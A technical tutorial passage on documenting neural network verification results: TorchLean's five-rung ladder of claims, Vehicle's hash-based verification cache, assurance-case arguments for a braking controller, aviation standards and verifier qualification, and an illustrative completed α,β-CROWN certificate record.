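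An ordinary α,β-CROWN run may not save a certificate file. Under TorchLean's instructions for the leaf-list format, the user exports one by downloading a separate controller-training repository, adding export code to its verification script and setting the variable ABCROWN_CERT_OUT to a file path.

### TorchLean's ladder of claims

TorchLean's documentation recommends following the word "verified" with a noun, such as "verified shape check" or "verified interval bound". It ranks claims about a network in five levels, each of which needs more evidence than the one below.

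An example classifier has two inputs and scores class 0 as ReLU(x1 + x2) + 0.7 and class 1 as ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). The margin of class 0 over class 1 is the function g from earlier sections, and α-CROWN certifies a lower bound of 0.2 on it when both inputs lie in [−0.5, 1.5]. For each rung, the table gives a more accurate sentence than "We verified that the classifier is robust."

| Rung | What the developer can write |
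|---|---|
| The file runs | "The network file loads and returns two scores for each test input." |
| The graph is well formed | "The network's operations and dimensions fit together." |
| A checker accepts a certificate | "Lean recomputed the bounds in our certificate and accepted 0.2 as a lower bound on the margin over the box." |
| A theorem applies | "In exact arithmetic, class 0 scores higher for every input in the box, assuming that the checker's arithmetic is correct." |
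| The arithmetic is bridged | "Class 0 also scores higher in the 32-bit network, because rounding changes the margin by at most 0.00001." |

Even the last sentence covers only one box, so no rung supports the original claim.

Moving from the third rung to the fourth requires a soundness theorem that covers every operation in the network. The operations TorchLean has proved sound for interval bounds include weighted sums, elementwise products, ReLU, tanh, sigmoid, sine and cosine, but not convolution or softmax. TorchLean can still run some checks on a convolutional classifier, but the developer cannot claim the fourth rung without extending the proofs. A fourth-rung record should name the theorem, such as `crown_checker_encloses_semantics` for CROWN bounds.

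The fifth rung requires a proven bound on rounding error and an assumption that no calculation overflows. A successful run on a GPU supports only the first rung.

TorchLean also uses three words for the status of each part of a claim:

- **Proved** means that Lean has a theorem about an object defined in Lean.
- **Checked** means that Lean has recomputed an imported file's contents or tested its structure.
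- **Assumed** means that the claim depends on something Lean has not established.

A record that marks a result as "checked" should specify whether the check recomputed the bound or only tested the file's structure, because recomputation is much stronger evidence. For a leaf list, α,β-CROWN's bounds are still assumed to be correct. Recomputation also allows a small tolerance because the file stores rounded decimals. With a tolerance of 0.000001, Lean could accept a stated bound of 0.0000005 even if it computed −0.0000003. The record should therefore include the tolerance, and the margin should exceed it.

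TorchLean's *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean* condenses this into the rule "name the object, name the artifact, and name the boundary". One of the project's examples uses WildDet3D, a vision model that draws a three-dimensional box around an object in a photograph. Lean recomputes where the box would appear in the photograph. An accepted certificate proves that the box is in front of the camera and projects inside the photograph, but not that it surrounds the right object.

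### How Vehicle ties a result to a network file

Vehicle is a language for writing network properties in a form closer to ordinary mathematics than VNN-LIB. The user names a network in the specification and gives the path to its ONNX file when running the tool. Vehicle's *Verifying a specification* describes how the tool stores the result in a folder called a verification cache, which contains

- the path and hash of the specification, each network and each dataset
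- the low-level queries that Vehicle generated for each property
- a plan for combining the answers to those queries
- the verdict and any counterexamples

Later, the command "vehicle validate" recomputes the hashes and stops with an error if a network or dataset has changed. This takes far less time than another verification run, so a team can run the command after every software change. The command also fails if someone moves or renames a file.

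Matching hashes show that the files are the same, but not that the verifier was right. The documentation does not describe any protection for the stored verdict, so the team must prevent anyone from editing it. It also does not list the verifier's version or the hardware among the cache's contents, so the team must record those separately. Vehicle also reloads the network several times during verification without detecting changes. A user should make the network file read-only before starting, and compare its hash before and after verification.

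Vehicle can run only one verifier, Marabou. It can export its queries as VNN-LIB files for other tools, but a team that uses α,β-CROWN has to run those queries and link the answers to the hashes itself.

The stored result can also serve as a step in a larger proof. Vehicle's *Exporting to Agda* gives the example of a steering network that reads a car's current and previous sensor values, each between −3.25 and 3.25. The property is

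−1.25 < f(x) + 2·current − previous < 1.25

A proof in Agda, a language for machine-checked proofs, combines this with a model of the car to show that the car never leaves the road. Vehicle's *Exporting a specification to an ITP* explains that Agda runs the validation command and then relies on the cached result. Within one session, however, Agda may reuse an earlier validation result and fail to detect that the network has changed. Rocq, another proof assistant, can also validate the cache, but without a cache it treats the property as an axiom. The export to Isabelle, also a proof assistant, has no link to the cache, so the user has to keep the two consistent.

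### The record in an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. A CROWN record supports only the claim about the network's output.

Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, gives a three-step argument that suits this structure. In a simplified example, a network controls the braking of a car that follows another one. If the closing speed is v and the brakes reduce it at a rate of B, the car needs a distance of v²/(2B) to stop closing in. At 20 metres per second and B = 5 metres per second squared, that distance is 40 metres. The argument then needs three claims:

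1. **Network:** whenever the gap is longer than v²/(2B), the network orders braking at a rate of at least B.
2. **Conversion:** the network works with numbers between −1 and 1, and the surrounding program converts them correctly from and to physical units.
3. **System:** a car that brakes this hard from such a distance does not hit the car ahead.

A neural network verifier can prove the first claim, and the record described above documents it. Komendantskaya states the second and third claims for every network that has the required property. After retraining, engineers therefore need to repeat only the first proof, as long as the conversion and the physical model stay the same.

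The example assumes that the car ahead keeps a constant speed. If it brakes suddenly, the cars may collide even though the network's certificate is correct. An assurance case should list the constant speed as an assumption, along with accurate sensors and brakes that can deliver B on a wet road, and give test data for each. The case also needs evidence that the installed network has the recorded hash.

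### Aviation guidance and tool qualification

In *ForMuLA* (2023), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace examined how formal methods could supply evidence for approving machine-learning components. Their example was a remaining-life estimator, like the Collins Aerospace networks in the VNN-COMP competition. *ForMuLA* is a research report, so following it does not guarantee approval.

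ISO/IEC 24029-2, a 2023 international standard that is not specific to aviation, sets out a methodology for selecting, applying and managing formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. The evidence record covers much of what such an assessment has to document.

The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International have been developing ED-324/ARP6983, a process standard for aviation products that use machine learning. It was still a draft in 2025, so a team should ask its certification authority which edition, if any, it accepts.

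The verifier may need qualification, which means showing that it is reliable enough for the team's use. DO-178C, the established standard for airborne software, requires this if a tool replaces, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. The requirements are lighter for a tool that can only miss an error than for one that can introduce an error into the aircraft's software, but they can become stricter if the team uses the tool's result to justify skipping other checks.

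By that rule, a team that uses α,β-CROWN only to find counterexamples would not need to qualify it, because engineers can confirm each counterexample by running the network. A team that relies directly on a "holds" verdict would need to qualify the verifier. That would be difficult because α,β-CROWN is a large research program that also depends on PyTorch, graphics-card software and sometimes Gurobi. If a smaller, separate program fully checks each certificate, and not only its structure, the team could seek to qualify that program instead.

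### A completed record

This record is for the two-score classifier. The bounds follow from the earlier calculations, but the file names, hashes, running time and checker result are invented for illustration.

```
CLAIM
For all x1 and x2 in [-0.5, 1.5], class 0 scores
higher than class 1 in exact arithmetic.

NETWORK AND PROPERTY
Network:        two_score.onnx, SHA-256 4be1...90d7
Preprocessing:  none
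Property:       two_score.vnnlib, SHA-256 a27c...13f8
Region:         -0.5 <= x1 <= 1.5, -0.5 <= x2 <= 1.5

VERIFICATION RUN
Verifier:       alpha-beta-CROWN, main repository,
                commit 6b8bbcf; auto_LiRPA 0.7.0
Settings:       config.yaml, SHA-256 77d0...b24e
                alpha-CROWN, seed 1, deterministic mode on
Precision:      verifier 64-bit; deployed network 32-bit
Hardware:       32 virtual CPUs, 128 GB of memory;
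                A10G graphics card with 24 GB
Time:           4 s used; limit 60 s

RESULT
Verdict:        holds ("unsat")
Lowest margin:  0.1999, rounded down
Counts:         1 attempted, 1 proved, 0 violated,
                0 unknown, 0 timed out, 0 crashed

CERTIFICATE
File:           two_score_cert.json, SHA-256 e815...4ac9
Checker:        TorchLean, commit 51f2c08; Lean 4.32.0
Tolerance:      0.00001
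Answer:         accepted; Lean recomputed every bound

STATUS
Proved:         soundness of the bounding rules used
Checked:        all bounds in the certificate
Assumed:        correct conversion from ONNX and VNN-LIB;
                correct arithmetic in the checker
Not claimed:    behaviour outside the box; effect of
                rounding in the deployed network
```

The record reaches the fourth rung of TorchLean's ladder. To reach the fifth, the team would have to prove that rounding in the deployed network cannot reduce the margin of 0.1999 to zero.

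A reviewer can start with these questions:

- Does the installed network have the recorded hash?
- Does the property file describe a violation, and does its region contain any inputs?
- Are the region's limits in the units that the network receives?
- How many properties did the team try, and what happened to the ones it could not prove?
- Is the smallest margin larger than both the possible rounding error and the checker's tolerance?
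- What evidence supports each item marked "assumed"?
- Can someone outside the team run the checker using only the archived files?
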